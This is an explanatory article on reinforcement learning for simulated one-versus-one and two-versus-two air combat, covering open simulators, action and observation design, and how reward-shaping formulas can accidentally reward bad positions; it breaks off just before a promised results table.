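# Reinforcement learning for simulated one-versus-one and two-versus-two air combat: task design, self-play and missile engagements

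## What a simulated air-combat task is made of

Simulated air combat is a test problem for automatic decision-making in which a program flies fighter aircraft against opponents inside a computer model. Much of the recent work uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) trace the problem back to Isaacs's mathematics of pursuit games and to a NASA program of the 1970s that simulated one-against-one fights. They also counted Google Scholar entries with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title, and found 3 for 2017, 48 for 2023 and 38 for 2024. Only six of the 22 studies in the survey's summary table come with open code, which limits how much of this work outsiders can check.

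The fights are usually small, one aircraft against one (1v1) or two against two (2v2).

### One engagement, term by term

*B-ACE* (Kuroswiski, Wu and Passaro, 2024) presents an open simulator of the same name for long-range combat, which is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. Suppose one blue aircraft defends a point and one red aircraft flies towards it. The program that flies blue is the *agent*. The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including each aircraft's position, speed, direction and remaining missiles. The agent often receives only part of the state, which is called partial observability. In B-ACE, the radar detects enemies only within a 60-degree field of view in front of the aircraft, out to 50 nautical miles (about 93 km).

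Each simulated second, the agent chooses an *action*: a change of heading, a change of altitude, how hard to turn, and whether to fire. The simulator then moves everything forward and returns a single number, the *reward*. One fight from start to finish is an *episode*. B-ACE stops an episode after 30 simulated minutes by default, so the agent makes at most 1,800 decisions. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In this field it is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts that network.

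Now let blue fire twice. The first missile misses and the second hits, and with red gone blue has completed its mission. B-ACE's default settings charge 0.1 for each launch and 0.5 for a miss, and pay 3 for a hit and 10 for the mission. The total is

−0.1 − 0.5 − 0.1 + 3 + 10 = 12.3

and this sum over the episode is the *return*. (Had red's missile hit blue, the settings would have taken off 5.) The sum leaves out some very small payments, such as 0.001 for keeping the enemy on radar. These are *reward shaping*: frequent small rewards that guide learning while the result of the fight is still far off.

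Learning algorithms look for the policy with the highest expected return, and they usually discount later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at decision t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The choice of γ matters a lot in a long fight. If blue completes its mission after ten minutes, with one decision per second, the 10 points are worth about 0.02 at the start of the episode when γ = 0.99, and about 5.5 when γ = 0.999. With the smaller value, the difference between winning and losing would barely affect the agent's early decisions unless shaping rewards also favoured winning.

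A return also depends on how the task's designer chose to assign rewards. An agent that never fires, but keeps red away until the time window closes, collects the same 10 points for the mission. Kuroswiski and colleagues intended this, since deterring an enemy is a legitimate way to defend a position. But an average return of 10 doesn't show whether blue shot anything down. Returns can't be compared directly between simulators either. In *Light Aircraft Game* (Cao, 2025), an agent gains 200 points for a kill and loses 200 for being shot down.

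Two learning algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) runs a batch of episodes with the current policy, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, while limiting how far each update can change the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores and reuses past experience, trains additional networks to estimate the return from each action, and adds a bonus for random action choices so that exploration continues.

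Whether PPO or SAC works better depends on the task and the tuning. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, trained both on a 2v2 long-range fight, five times each, for 500,000 steps per run. SAC learned stably but settled at a lower reward than PPO. In one of the two set-ups, SAC took 5.7 hours and PPO took 6.8. They left nearly all settings at the software library's defaults, so a tuned SAC might well have closed the reward gap.

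### Within and beyond visual range

In combat within visual range (WVR), or dogfighting, each aircraft manoeuvres to point its nose at an opponent. Greco (2026) describes fights at short distances and high angular rates, in which small changes in timing and geometry can decide the outcome. The agent has to control the aircraft continuously against an opponent that reacts. The best-known demonstrations are of WVR combat, including the flight tests in which DARPA, the US defence research agency, had software fly an F-16 against a human pilot.

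Beyond visual range (BVR), the aircraft fight by radar and guided missile, often from dozens of miles apart. Edvards Scukins and colleagues, who introduced the simulator *BVR Gym* (2024), say they study this kind of combat because long-range missiles are often the first weapon used. Fewer decisions matter in such a fight, and their results come late. In B-ACE, for instance, the aircraft that launches a missile must keep its radar on the target until the missile is within 10 nautical miles and can pursue on its own, so firing restricts where the aircraft can point for some time afterwards. Even so, two aircraft flying straight at each other from the edge of radar range at B-ACE's default top speed of 650 knots meet in about two minutes and twenty seconds.

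Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, count a simulator as BVR only if its released tasks have agents use guided missiles beyond visual range. By that rule, Light Aircraft Game is a close-combat environment even though it has missile tasks, and Pierron and Lahire class it the same way.

### What JSBSim computes

Most of these simulators get their flight physics from JSBSim, an open-source flight dynamics model that calculates how an aircraft moves. JSBSim's *Overview* explains that, at each small time step, the program adds up the forces and moments (twisting forces) produced by the control inputs and the surrounding air, then updates the aircraft's velocity, orientation and position. The model has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for rotation, so a simulated aircraft can roll, pitch and yaw as well as travel.

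The forces come from a sum of parts. JSBSim's *Forces and Moments* describes how the program can build up lift from the contributions of the wing, the elevator and the flaps. In simplified form,

lift = ½ρV² × S × (C₁ + C₂ + C₃)

where ρ is air density, V airspeed, S wing area, and each C a coefficient for one part of the aircraft, which modellers take from flight test reports or textbooks or calculate with other software. The formula shows why an agent cannot simply turn towards its enemy whenever it likes. Lift falls with the square of speed and in proportion to air density, so a slow aircraft, or one high up in thin air, has less force available for a turn.

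JSBSim simulates only the aircraft's motion, so the designers of each environment have to add radar, combat missiles, damage and opponents. The aircraft models are also approximations. JSBSim's developers state that models named after military aircraft draw only on public information and are "for educational or entertainment uses only". An "F-16" in a published study is a reasonable textbook version of the aircraft, and win rates measured with it don't necessarily apply to the real one.

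B-ACE does not use JSBSim. Its aircraft follow commands for heading, altitude and turning force. They always fly at full thrust and use no fuel, and their speed and turning ability vary linearly with altitude. Kuroswiski and colleagues argue that with detailed physics, the policy would have to learn basic flying before it could learn any tactics. The simpler model also saves computing time, as Pierron and Lahire report that JSBSim-based studies tend to be limited by the processor.

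### Four open environments

An *environment* is a simulator packaged for learning. It defines the observations, actions, rewards and rules for ending an episode. Its standard interface, usually Gymnasium, lets existing PPO or SAC code run on it with little change. The four environments below are open to anyone. Their opponents are either scripted, following hand-written rules, or come from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself.

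| Environment | Range | Flight model | Missiles | Team sizes | Opponents | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Aircraft Game (LAG), 2022 | WVR | JSBSim | In some tasks; the agent dodges or fires them | 1v1, 2v2 | Scripted; self-play | Open code |
| BVR Gym, 2024 | BVR | JSBSim | Yes; launch is automatic | 1v1 | Scripted (behaviour tree); self-play | Open code |
| B-ACE, 2024 | BVR | Own simplified model in the Godot game engine | Yes; the agent fires | 2v2 in the published training runs | Scripted, from a passive "Duck" to aggressive fighters; self-play | Open code |
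| BVR Sim, 2026 | BVR | JSBSim, several aircraft types | Yes; the agent decides when, the simulator picks the target | 1v1 to 10v10 | Scripted, from straight-line flight to aggressive; self-play | Open code, GPLv3 licence |

Much of this table is based on a comparison by Sun and Tan, who built BVR Sim, the only one of the four packages with a tick in every row. Some of their rows, such as mixed aircraft types in one fight, describe features that they set out to add. They say that a cross means only that they found no documented or direct support in the public release. The comparison is a fair guide to what each package contains, but it doesn't reliably show which is best for a given study.

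Simulation speed usually gets too little attention. BVR Sim's faster version runs about 144 decision steps per second in a 2v2 fight on a desktop processor. Sun and Tan's own 2v2 training runs took about 22.5 million steps, which at that rate is about 43 hours of simulation in a single process, before any time spent on learning. Simulation times this long help explain why so many studies report only a few training runs.

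### Light Aircraft Game's ladder of tasks

LAG, which Qihan Liu and colleagues released in 2022, divides air combat into tasks of increasing difficulty. Cao sets them out in three groups.

*SingleControl* has no enemy. The agent learns to keep one aircraft stable and to manoeuvre it using the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The later tasks use the trained controller for hierarchical control, in which a higher-level policy sets targets for direction, altitude and speed, and the controller flies the aircraft to them.

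*SingleCombat* is a 1v1 task with several versions. In NoWeapon, neither aircraft can shoot, and the agent has to get behind the opponent and stay there at a safe, controlled distance. Cao compares this version to reconnaissance. In Dodge Missile, launches follow predefined rules and the agent learns to evade. In Shoot Missile, the agent learns to launch missiles. Successful shots are so rare at the start of training that the designers give the policy prior knowledge about when to fire.

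*DualCombat* puts two aircraft on each side. The aims stay the same, but teammates have to coordinate. The first release of LAG offered only self-play for 2v2. A Peking University group added tasks, with and without missiles, in which two learning agents face two opponents controlled by the built-in AI, as PKU-MARL's *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* documents.

The main reason for the ladder is that an untrained agent gets almost no useful feedback from the full problem. Its random controls crash the aircraft long before it could win a missile fight, so it never receives the reward for winning. Learning to handle the aircraft also takes a long time. Pierron and Lahire cite a Lockheed Martin team whose low-level manoeuvring policies took nearly a month to train in JSBSim, while the networks that chose between them took up to a week. Training those policies once and reusing them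 saves repeating that work. B-ACE and BVR Sim skip the lowest rung by supplying a conventional controller or an aircraft that simply follows commands.

The drawback of this progression is that each task tests a narrower skill than its name suggests. A good NoWeapon score shows that the agent can hold a position behind an aircraft that never fires at it. An agent that does well in Dodge Missile has learned to evade missiles launched by a fixed rule, which may not prepare it for an opponent that waits for a better moment to fire.

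### Who builds them, and what for

Many of the people who build these tasks work in or near the armed forces. Kuroswiski is a lieutenant colonel and fighter pilot in the Brazilian Air Force. The force's Institute for Advanced Studies developed the simulator that Dantas and colleagues used. Tan is at China's Air Force Engineering University, and Lahire, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, works for the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation. LAG has been used more in academic research, and Cao treats it mainly as a benchmark for algorithms that train several agents at once.

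Their stated purposes differ. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gives pilot training as the chief motive. The computer-controlled aircraft in today's training simulators behave predictably, so instructors have to steer many of them by hand. The survey also lists mission planning and the development of tactics as uses. BVR Gym is meant for developing tactics, because working out new ones can take expert pilots many hours and a small change in equipment may make the old ones useless. Kuroswiski and colleagues describe B-ACE as "not overly realistic". They wanted a shared simulator on which different groups could test algorithms and compare results, because military simulators are mostly closed to outsiders. Sun and Tan likewise present BVR Sim as a research tool, not a model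 of operational combat.

These purposes call for different evidence. A training opponent should behave like a plausible human adversary, so an agent that wins every fight with a trick no pilot would try is a bad training opponent, however high its return. Tactics researchers might be looking for such a trick, provided it doesn't depend on a flaw in the simulated missile. A comparison of algorithms can use a crude missile model as long as every algorithm faces the same one.

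## Choosing what the agent sees and controls

Before training, researchers decide which commands the agent can give, how often it can give them and what information it receives. These choices determine how much of the flying the agent has to learn, and so affect what the win rates mean. Papers tend to describe them in a technical paragraph well before the win rates, where readers can easily skip them.

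### Stick and throttle, or heading and speed

The most direct design gives the agent a pilot's controls. In Greco's JSBSim tasks, the policy outputs four continuous numbers at each step, for the ailerons (which roll the aircraft), the elevator (pitch), the rudder (yaw) and the throttle. Even if each control had only ten settings, there would be 10,000 possible combinations per decision.

Flying with stick, rudder and throttle is hard to learn even without an enemy. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the test pilot Gregory Search had agents use these controls to fly a simulated F-16 down a straight corridor about 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide. Agents trained with PPO only sometimes reached the far end, while an ordinary autopilot and a very simple controller that Search built by hand did so reliably. The hand-built controller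 worked with a wide range of settings in pitch but only a narrow range in roll, where the F-16 is less stable and corrections have to come faster.

Search's trials took one week and had no reported success percentages, so they are weak evidence of what more training could achieve. Pierron and Lahire describe a study by De Marco and colleagues in which an agent did learn to fly a JSBSim F-16 through random waypoints with direct control, even with noisy sensors.

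Even an agent with "direct" control of the stick depends on a controller that somebody else wrote. The F-16 is unstable by design, so a flight computer turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces.

Hierarchical control, in which the policy only sets targets for heading, altitude and speed, makes that lower layer do much more. Sun and Tan describe the commands in Light Aircraft Game (LAG) as MultiDiscrete(3,5,3) and those in their own BVR Sim as MultiDiscrete(15,15,9,2). MultiDiscrete is Gymnasium's name for an action that consists of several choices, each from a short list. LAG has three options for altitude, five for heading and three for speed. BVR Sim has 15 for heading, 15 for altitude, nine for speed and two for firing or holding fire. The number of possible actions per decision is therefore

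LAG: 3 × 5 × 3 = 45

BVR Sim: 15 × 15 × 9 × 2 = 4,050

LAG has 45 manoeuvre commands, and its missile tasks add a yes-or-no choice to fire, which gives 90 possible combinations. BVR Sim has 2,025 manoeuvre commands, excluding the fire command, which is 45 times as many as LAG.

A policy network usually makes each choice separately, so it needs one output for each option rather than one for each combination: 15 + 15 + 9 + 2 = 41 for BVR Sim, and 11 for LAG. The drawback is that, for a given observation, the choices are independent of each other. Suppose that turning hard left while diving and turning hard right while climbing are equally good. A policy that splits evenly between left and right, and between diving and climbing, will also turn left while climbing a quarter of the time.

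Most of BVR Sim's extra options are finer steps. The heading commands run from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right in steps of about 6.4 degrees, and the speed commands go up or down by as much as 80 metres per second in steps of 20. No fighter can turn 45 degrees in the 0.4 seconds before the next decision, so the heading command probably determines how hard the aircraft turns more than the heading it reaches. In B-ACE, the agent can request a heading change of up to 180 degrees, so it can reverse course, a typical manoeuvre in long-range combat, with a single command.

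Cao compares agents with and without the hierarchy in LAG's unarmed 2v2 task. Agents trained by self-play with HAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, ended with a return of 31.61 with the hierarchy and −66.92 without it. With HASAC, the corresponding version of SAC, the returns were 30.20 with it and 7.82 without it. However, HASAC also reached about 30 without the hierarchy against the scripted baseline. Returns in self-play depend on how good the opposing copy is, and Cao gives only one figure per condition, so I would not conclude from these results that the hierarchy is necessary.

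The upper level can choose between behaviours instead of headings. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained a "commander" policy that picks one of three lower-level policies for each aircraft: engage (get behind the enemy), attack (destroy it) or defend (keep away from it). The chosen policy then moves the control surfaces and throttle and fires the cannon. The team chose the three options from its knowledge of real combat. Training still shapes how an aircraft attacks, for example, but the commander can't add a fourth behaviour.

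### How often the agent decides

The agent makes a decision every 0.4 seconds in BVR Sim's benchmark scenarios and every 10 seconds in BVR Gym's duel task. The flight physics updates much more often. In BVR Sim's faster version, JSBSim advances at most 0.02 seconds per step, so at least 20 physics steps pass between decisions.

Two B-ACE aircraft flying toward each other at top speed from the edge of radar range meet in two minutes and twenty seconds. In that time, an agent gets about 350 decisions at BVR Sim's interval and 14 at BVR Gym's 10-second interval. In 10 seconds, each aircraft covers 3.3 km, and a missile at B-ACE's maximum speed covers 10 km. An interval this long rules out tactics that need finer timing, such as turning just before a missile arrives or reacting quickly when the opponent changes direction. It would also make dogfighting close to impossible, because the cannon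 in Selmonaj and colleagues' simulator reaches 3.5 km, and an aircraft could cross nearly all of that distance between two decisions.

An interval of 0.4 seconds allows these tactics but is too long for steadying an unstable aircraft, which BVR Sim leaves to the controller. The main drawback of the short interval is that it makes learning harder. A ten-minute fight contains 1,500 decisions at this interval, compared with 60 at 10 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a reward at the end of the fight is worth about 55% of its full value at the start when decisions come every 10 seconds, but less than a millionth when they come every 0.4 seconds. Designers can bring this back to about 55% by raising the discount factor to about 0.9996, but the algorithm still has to identify which of the 1,500 decisions mattered.

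Short intervals can also make exploration harder. Early in training the agent's commands are close to random, and random turns that last 0.4 seconds mostly cancel out, while a random turn held for 10 seconds takes the aircraft somewhere new.

Hierarchical controllers often make high-level decisions infrequently, but they don't have to. Selmonaj and colleagues' commander keeps each choice for at most 15 lower-level steps, or 0.15 seconds at 0.01 seconds per step. Pierron and Lahire describe ENACTIVE, a method by Piao and colleagues that learns when to decide as well as what to decide. It runs on a closed simulator, so outsiders can't easily check how much the flexible timing helps.

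### Vectors and tables

LAG gives the agent a flat vector, a single list of numbers in a fixed order. The list has 15 or 21 numbers in 1v1, depending on the task, and 27 or 33 per agent in 2v2. These sizes fit a layout of nine numbers for the agent's own aircraft, six for each other aircraft, and six more for a missile. The network learns what each number means from its place in the list, so a policy trained on 15 numbers can't accept 27 without changes to the network.

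BVR Sim uses a table with one row for each aircraft or missile and 40 columns for features such as position, motion, team and threat. The 1v1 table has three rows (120 numbers) and the 2v2 table has five (200 numbers). Both tables have one row left for a missile after the aircraft, so a second missile in the air would seem to have no row. Zeros fill the rows of absent objects.

The advantage of the table is that a network designed for it can process every row in the same way and can apply what it learns about one enemy to another. Most of this benefit disappears if the designer joins the rows into one long vector for a standard network. Sun and Tan offer the table as a basis for future work and don't test it against a flat vector.

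Observations can also include estimates computed in advance. B-ACE gives the agent the estimated maximum range of its own missile against the enemy it is tracking, and of the enemy's missile against the agent's aircraft. Kuroswiski and colleagues obtained these estimates by fitting a formula to the results of many simulated launches. The agent can therefore learn when to approach or turn away without first learning how far a missile flies, but the trained policy would need the same estimates in any other environment.

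Giving an agent more information doesn't always help. In the corridor task, Search's agents did better when they received only the distances to the walls than when they also received the aircraft's own state, including its speed and orientation. Even with the distances alone, they weren't reliable. An agent could in principle learn to ignore inputs it doesn't need, but that takes training.

### What the agent cannot see

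Under full observability, the observation o contains everything relevant in the state s. If the observation omits part of the state, two different states can produce the same observation. The policy π(a | o), which gives the probability of each action a for an observation o, is then the same in both states, even if the agent should turn in one and not in the other.

In BVR Gym, according to Pierron and Lahire, the agent always sees the enemy aircraft but not the missile's position after launch. At a given moment, it may therefore be unable to distinguish a missile that is about to hit from one that has run out of speed. A record of the recent past helps because the agent can take into account how long the missile has been flying. BVR Gym's observation is a 40-by-15 array that includes this kind of history. Other designers use networks with built-in memory, as Bae and colleagues did for a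 simulated radar whose errors grew with distance.

B-ACE hides enemies outside the radar's 60-degree field of view, which covers about 8% of the directions around the aircraft. An agent that turns its tail to an incoming missile loses sight of the aircraft that fired it. Pierron and Lahire add that teammates don't share radar contacts, so one agent may see an enemy that the other can't.

Many studies avoid the problem of limited sensing by always showing the agent its opponent. The Lockheed Martin team gave its agents the full state, including information about the opponent, and several studies on the closed Chinese simulator WUKONG also made the opponent permanently visible. This speeds up learning, but the agent never has to search for an opponent or remember where one went during training.

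The label "partially observable" isn't specific enough either, so anyone judging a study needs to find out exactly what the agent can't see. Cao and MARLlib's *Environments*, the documentation of a software library for multi-agent learning, both apply the label to LAG, while Pierron and Lahire list LAG as having no radar. These descriptions are compatible because the agent's fifteen numbers can't hold everything that JSBSim tracks, but LAG has no radar model that could lose the enemy.

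The gap matters for real aircraft. TWZ's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* points out that a radar in the nose covers only a cone ahead, and that an aircraft's sensors become much less useful at very close range. Search notes that in the test flights of VISTA, the modified F-16 that DARPA used, the agent received the adversary's data directly instead of having to rely on sensors. Those flights therefore tested manoeuvring against a human pilot, but not keeping track of the opponent.

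### One policy in five aircraft

Sun and Tan tested how much a policy depends on the controller beneath it. They trained one PPO policy on the F-16 alone and another on five aircraft types. They then stopped all learning and had each policy fly each aircraft in 960 one-against-one fights per condition, against a fixed scripted opponent. Each aircraft used controller settings made for it in the "matched" condition and the F-16's settings in the "F-16 settings" condition. The table gives win rates in per cent, with a scripted policy called Rule A for comparison.

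| Aircraft flown | Trained on F-16, matched | Trained on F-16, F-16 settings | Trained on all five, matched | Trained on all five, F-16 settings | Rule A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.81 | 53.13 | 65.85 | 65.63 | 31.88 |
| F-15 | 47.40 | 24.90 | 52.92 | 35.71 | 3.82 |
| F/A-18 | 22.00 | 1.88 | 33.54 | 0.78 | 11.41 |
| F-22 | 80.11 | 0.00 | 77.08 | 0.34 | 44.31 |
| F-4N | 32.47 | 26.04 | 47.08 | 44.68 | 8.75 |
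| Mean | 46.96 | 21.19 | 55.29 | 29.43 | 20.03 |

With matched controllers, the policy trained only on the F-16 won 46.96% of its fights on average. When every aircraft used the F-16's controller settings, the policy won 21.19%, about the same as Rule A. Its win rate in the F-22 fell from 80.11% to 0.00%. Across the four aircraft it had not trained on, it averaged 45.50% with matched controllers and 13.21% with the F-16's settings.

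Training on more aircraft didn't make up for a badly tuned controller. The policy trained on all five aircraft, including the F-22, won only 0.34% of its F-22 fights when the controller used the F-16's settings. A policy that outputs only a target heading and speed can do little when the controller can't achieve them. Sun and Tan report only win rates, so it isn't clear whether these aircraft crashed or flew too badly to fight.

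In the F-16 row, the two controller conditions are identical, and the results differ by only 0.3 points for one policy and 0.2 for the other. Chance can therefore hardly explain the collapse in the F-22. The comparison between the two policies is much less certain, because only summary figures survive from this experiment and the policy trained on all five aircraft may have done better partly because of a lucky training run. Some figures also don't fit the stated number of fights. For example, a win rate of 22.00% is impossible with 960 fights, since 211 wins would give 21.98% and 212 would give 22.08%.

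With matched controllers, the policy trained only on the F-16 beat Rule A's win rate in all five aircraft, so some of what it learned carried over. But part of an agent's apparent skill comes from its controller. The aircraft also contributes, since Rule A also did best in the F-22. The controller's effect complicates comparisons in LAG, where the lower-level controller is a trained network, because two groups that each train their own could get different win rates from the same tactical algorithm.

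## Manoeuvring for position without weapons

Light Aircraft Game's NoWeapon task has no missiles and therefore no victory to reward, so the designers have to define a good position, behind the opponent at a safe, controlled distance, with a formula. The agent learns whatever behaviour the formula rewards, including behaviour the designers did not intend.

### Two angles and a distance

Two angles describe most of the geometry. The *antenna train angle* is measured between the agent's nose and the line to the opponent, and is 0° when the agent points straight at the opponent. The *aspect angle* is measured between the opponent's tail and the line to the agent, and is 0° when the agent is directly behind. A fighter pilot would want both angles near zero, at a suitable distance, because guns point forwards and the aircraft in front can't return fire.

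An older measure, the McGrew score, combines both angles with the range. *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning* (2020) used it for an unarmed pursuit task in a simulator from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The score approaches 1 when the agent follows its opponent at the desired range and is close to 0 when the opponent follows the agent. The desired range in this task is about 530 metres, midway between the gun's minimum and maximum range.

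LAG's reward for position, called the *posture reward*, has the same components but treats bad positions differently. It multiplies an orientation factor by a range factor. As Cao describes them, the orientation factor is positive when the agent heads towards the enemy and carries a penalty when the enemy targets the agent. The range factor is positive inside an effective engagement zone and negative when the aircraft are too far apart.

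A separate *altitude reward* keeps the agent away from the ground. It consists of two penalties, each between −1 and 0. One applies when the aircraft flies too slowly below a safe altitude, and the other when it sinks below a danger altitude. Together they can lower the reward by up to 2, so an agent whose opponent dives towards the ground may score higher by breaking off than by following it down.

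### When two penalties multiply into a reward

Cao describes the posture factors in words, without formulas, so the numbers below are illustrative. Let A be the angle between the agent's nose and the line to the opponent, and B the angle between the opponent's nose and the line to the agent. A simple pair of factors that fits the description is

orientation = ½(cos A − cos B)

range = 1 − d/5, but never below −1

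where d is the distance in kilometres. The range factor is positive within 5 km and negative beyond that.

| Geometry | Orientation | Posture reward at 1 km | Posture reward at 8 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent directly behind the opponent | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Head-on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opponent directly behind the agent | −1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

The rewards are in the right order at 1 km but reversed at 8 km, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number. An agent that runs away with the opponent on its tail earns 0.6 per step at 8 km, rising to 1 once the distance reaches 10 km. This is more than the 0.8 it would earn for achieving the goal of the task by staying 1 km behind the opponent.

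So the reward function Cao describes can reward an agent for a bad position. Whether LAG agents can exploit this depends on whether the range function in the code ever goes below zero, which is the first thing to check when judging a NoWeapon result. The range factor in the example also keeps rising as the distance shrinks, which would reward an agent for flying into its opponent's tail. A factor that peaks at a chosen distance, like the one in the McGrew score, fits "safe, controlled distance" better.

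Dantas and colleagues multiply an aircraft's angular advantage over the nearest opponent by the difference in airspeed, so that a good angle counts for less without the speed to use it. They set the product to zero unless the angular advantage is positive. Otherwise, a slow aircraft with a faster one on its tail would collect a reward, because two negative values multiply to a positive one.

### How shaping changes the best policy

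In armed tasks, positional rewards serve as shaping. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) uses a typical scheme. Agents gain 1,000 points for a victory and lose 1,000 for a defeat, plus a dense reward for angle and distance, because learning from the final result alone makes exploration very inefficient and training unstable. Shaping isn't strictly necessary, since Piao and colleagues, cited in the same paper, trained long-range agents with a reward based only on kills.

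An agent maximises its total reward, so small per-step rewards can outweigh the reward for a kill. At the illustrative 0.8 per step, an agent gains 200 points over 250 steps, which equals both LAG's reward for a kill in its armed tasks and its penalty for a crash. If a kill ends the episode, an agent with more than 250 steps left scores higher by following its opponent than by shooting it down. The opponent loses 0.8 per step, so it would lose fewer points by crashing immediately.

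These temptations are real only if the discount factor γ is high enough. An endless stream of 0.8 per step is worth 0.8/(1 − γ), which is 80 points at γ = 0.99, too little to outweigh 200, but 800 at γ = 0.999. Raising the discount factor to give more weight to the end of a long fight can therefore create both problems, even if the reward is unchanged.

Changing one positional term in the reward can also alter how an agent attacks. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), the Lockheed Martin team changed such a term and got policies that attacked from all sides, even head-on. The competition simulator's reward counted only damage, so the preference for one approach over another came from the terms the team added.

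In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a *potential* Φ(s), a number that is high in good positions. At each step the agent receives only the discounted change in potential,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over an episode of T steps, nearly everything cancels, because each potential after the first enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

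F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_(T−1) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on where the aircraft started, which the agent can't influence, so the shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount. An agent that flies in circles gains potential on one half of the circle and loses it on the other. Staying at a potential of 0.8 gives a shaping reward of −0.008 per step at γ = 0.99.

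This guarantee covers only the best possible policy, and a training run of limited length may still produce a different one. It also assumes that another reward defines the goal, and NoWeapon has no such reward. If LAG rewarded only changes in posture, every policy that avoided the altitude penalties would get the same return from a given start, and following the opponent would be worth no more than fleeing. Because the posture reward defines the goal in this task, its formula has to describe the intended behaviour correctly.

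### Greco's ACE

*ACE*, Greco's master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, gives an unusually complete account of what positional rewards do in practice. ACE (Autonomous Combat Environment) is a modular framework that lets a researcher swap the task, reward or algorithm separately. Its first stage is a set of "toy" tasks with simple equations of motion, and its second uses JSBSim with F-16s.

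Greco warns that poor reward shaping produces stable but useless behaviour such as "safe orbiting or indecisive chasing". Several reward terms in the thesis are meant to prevent specific failures. In the toy game Tag, where two agents chase each other, a penalty for matching directions discourages them from flying in parallel at a fixed distance. A constant deduction at every step stops an agent from building up a return by loitering.

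Tag is the closest of Greco's tasks to NoWeapon, since both agents are unarmed and each tries to trail the other. Greco also counts the steps each agent spends behind its opponent, which is much easier to interpret than a return. For example, the return of about 30 that Cao reports for one algorithm in NoWeapon can't be converted into time spent behind the opponent. Over 100 test episodes of Tag, one agent averaged 175 steps behind its opponent and the other 278, although both had started training from the same policy.

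The JSBSim stage is much harder. Before any dogfight, Greco trained agents to fly to a point that stayed fixed during each episode but changed between episodes. Agents trained with the best two methods, both of which provided some record of the recent past, got within 200 metres of the point in 44% of test episodes, compared with 28% for ordinary PPO. The agents in the dogfight results use the same stick-and-throttle controls but also face an opponent.

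#### The dogfight and its two rewards

Each dogfight starts from one of four arrangements of the two F-16s, some of which favour one side. The agents train without demonstrations or easier tasks first. They learn with recurrent PPO, a version of PPO whose network has a memory. One agent trains while the other stays frozen, and they swap after a set number of episodes.

Each aircraft has a weapon engagement zone, a cone in front of its nose, and the simulator counts damage when the opponent stays inside it for long enough. The agents don't have to fire, so the dogfight is still mostly a test of position, with a tighter definition of where the agent has to be.

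Greco compared two rewards. In the zero-sum version, each agent gets a score for angle, distance, closing speed and having the opponent in its zone, with a deduction for flying inverted. The step reward depends only on the difference between the scores:

r₀ = tanh(2(s₀ − s₁)), r₁ = −r₀

The tanh function maps the result to between −1 and 1. If only one aircraft crashes or leaves the permitted altitudes, it loses 5,000 points and its opponent gains 5,000.

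In the non-zero-sum version, each agent has its own reward, and both can do well or badly together. The basic part is

0.6 × distance + 0.05 × tail position + 0.35 × nose alignment

where the distance term peaks at 1 when the aircraft are 1,200 metres apart and falls towards −1 far away, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. An agent also gains 4 points per step while the opponent is in its zone and loses 4 while it is in the opponent's. The table applies these formulas to four positions at 1,200 metres.

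| Geometry at 1,200 m | Basic part | With the zone payments |
|---|---|---|
| Agent directly behind the opponent | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Head-on | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Side by side, flying in parallel | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Opponent directly behind the agent | 0.60 | −3.40 |

The basic part of the reward is nearly the same for being behind an opponent as for meeting it head-on, and it gives an aircraft being chased 0.60 per step just for being at the right distance. Nearly all the incentive to get behind comes from the zone rewards. Two agents flying side by side both earn 0.72 per step, even after a small time penalty. Two aircraft on opposite sides of a circle 1,200 metres across would earn the same, so agents still earn reward for the orbiting that Greco warns about.

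Multiplication causes a small problem here too. To discourage combat near the ground, the reward scales down all combat terms below 2,000 metres, which shrinks the penalties as well as the gains. An agent with an opponent 1,200 metres behind it loses about 0.26 points less per step at an altitude of 1,840 metres than at 2,000, even after the penalty for flying low. The agent still has no incentive to crash, because with Greco's discount factor of 0.99 it loses less than 1,000 points even in an endless chase, compared with 5,000 for a crash.

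The zero-sum reward has a different weakness. It subtracts one aircraft's score from the other's, so anything that affects both scores equally cancels out. The distance term is always the same for both aircraft, so it has no effect, and two agents that fly away from each other are not penalised for doing so.

The angle term may also cancel out. Greco defines the aspect angle as 0° directly behind the target, but the printed formula gives that position the lowest tail score. Under that definition, the two agents' angle terms are always equal and cancel, as does the bonus for closing in, so only the zone and the penalty for inverted flight can make their scores differ. If the code instead measures the angle from the target's nose, the term works as intended.

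#### What the agents learned

Greco froze the trained policies and ran ten test fights for each condition. Short training runs lasted about 2,500 episodes and long ones about 55,000. The figures are average hits per fight, with standard deviations.

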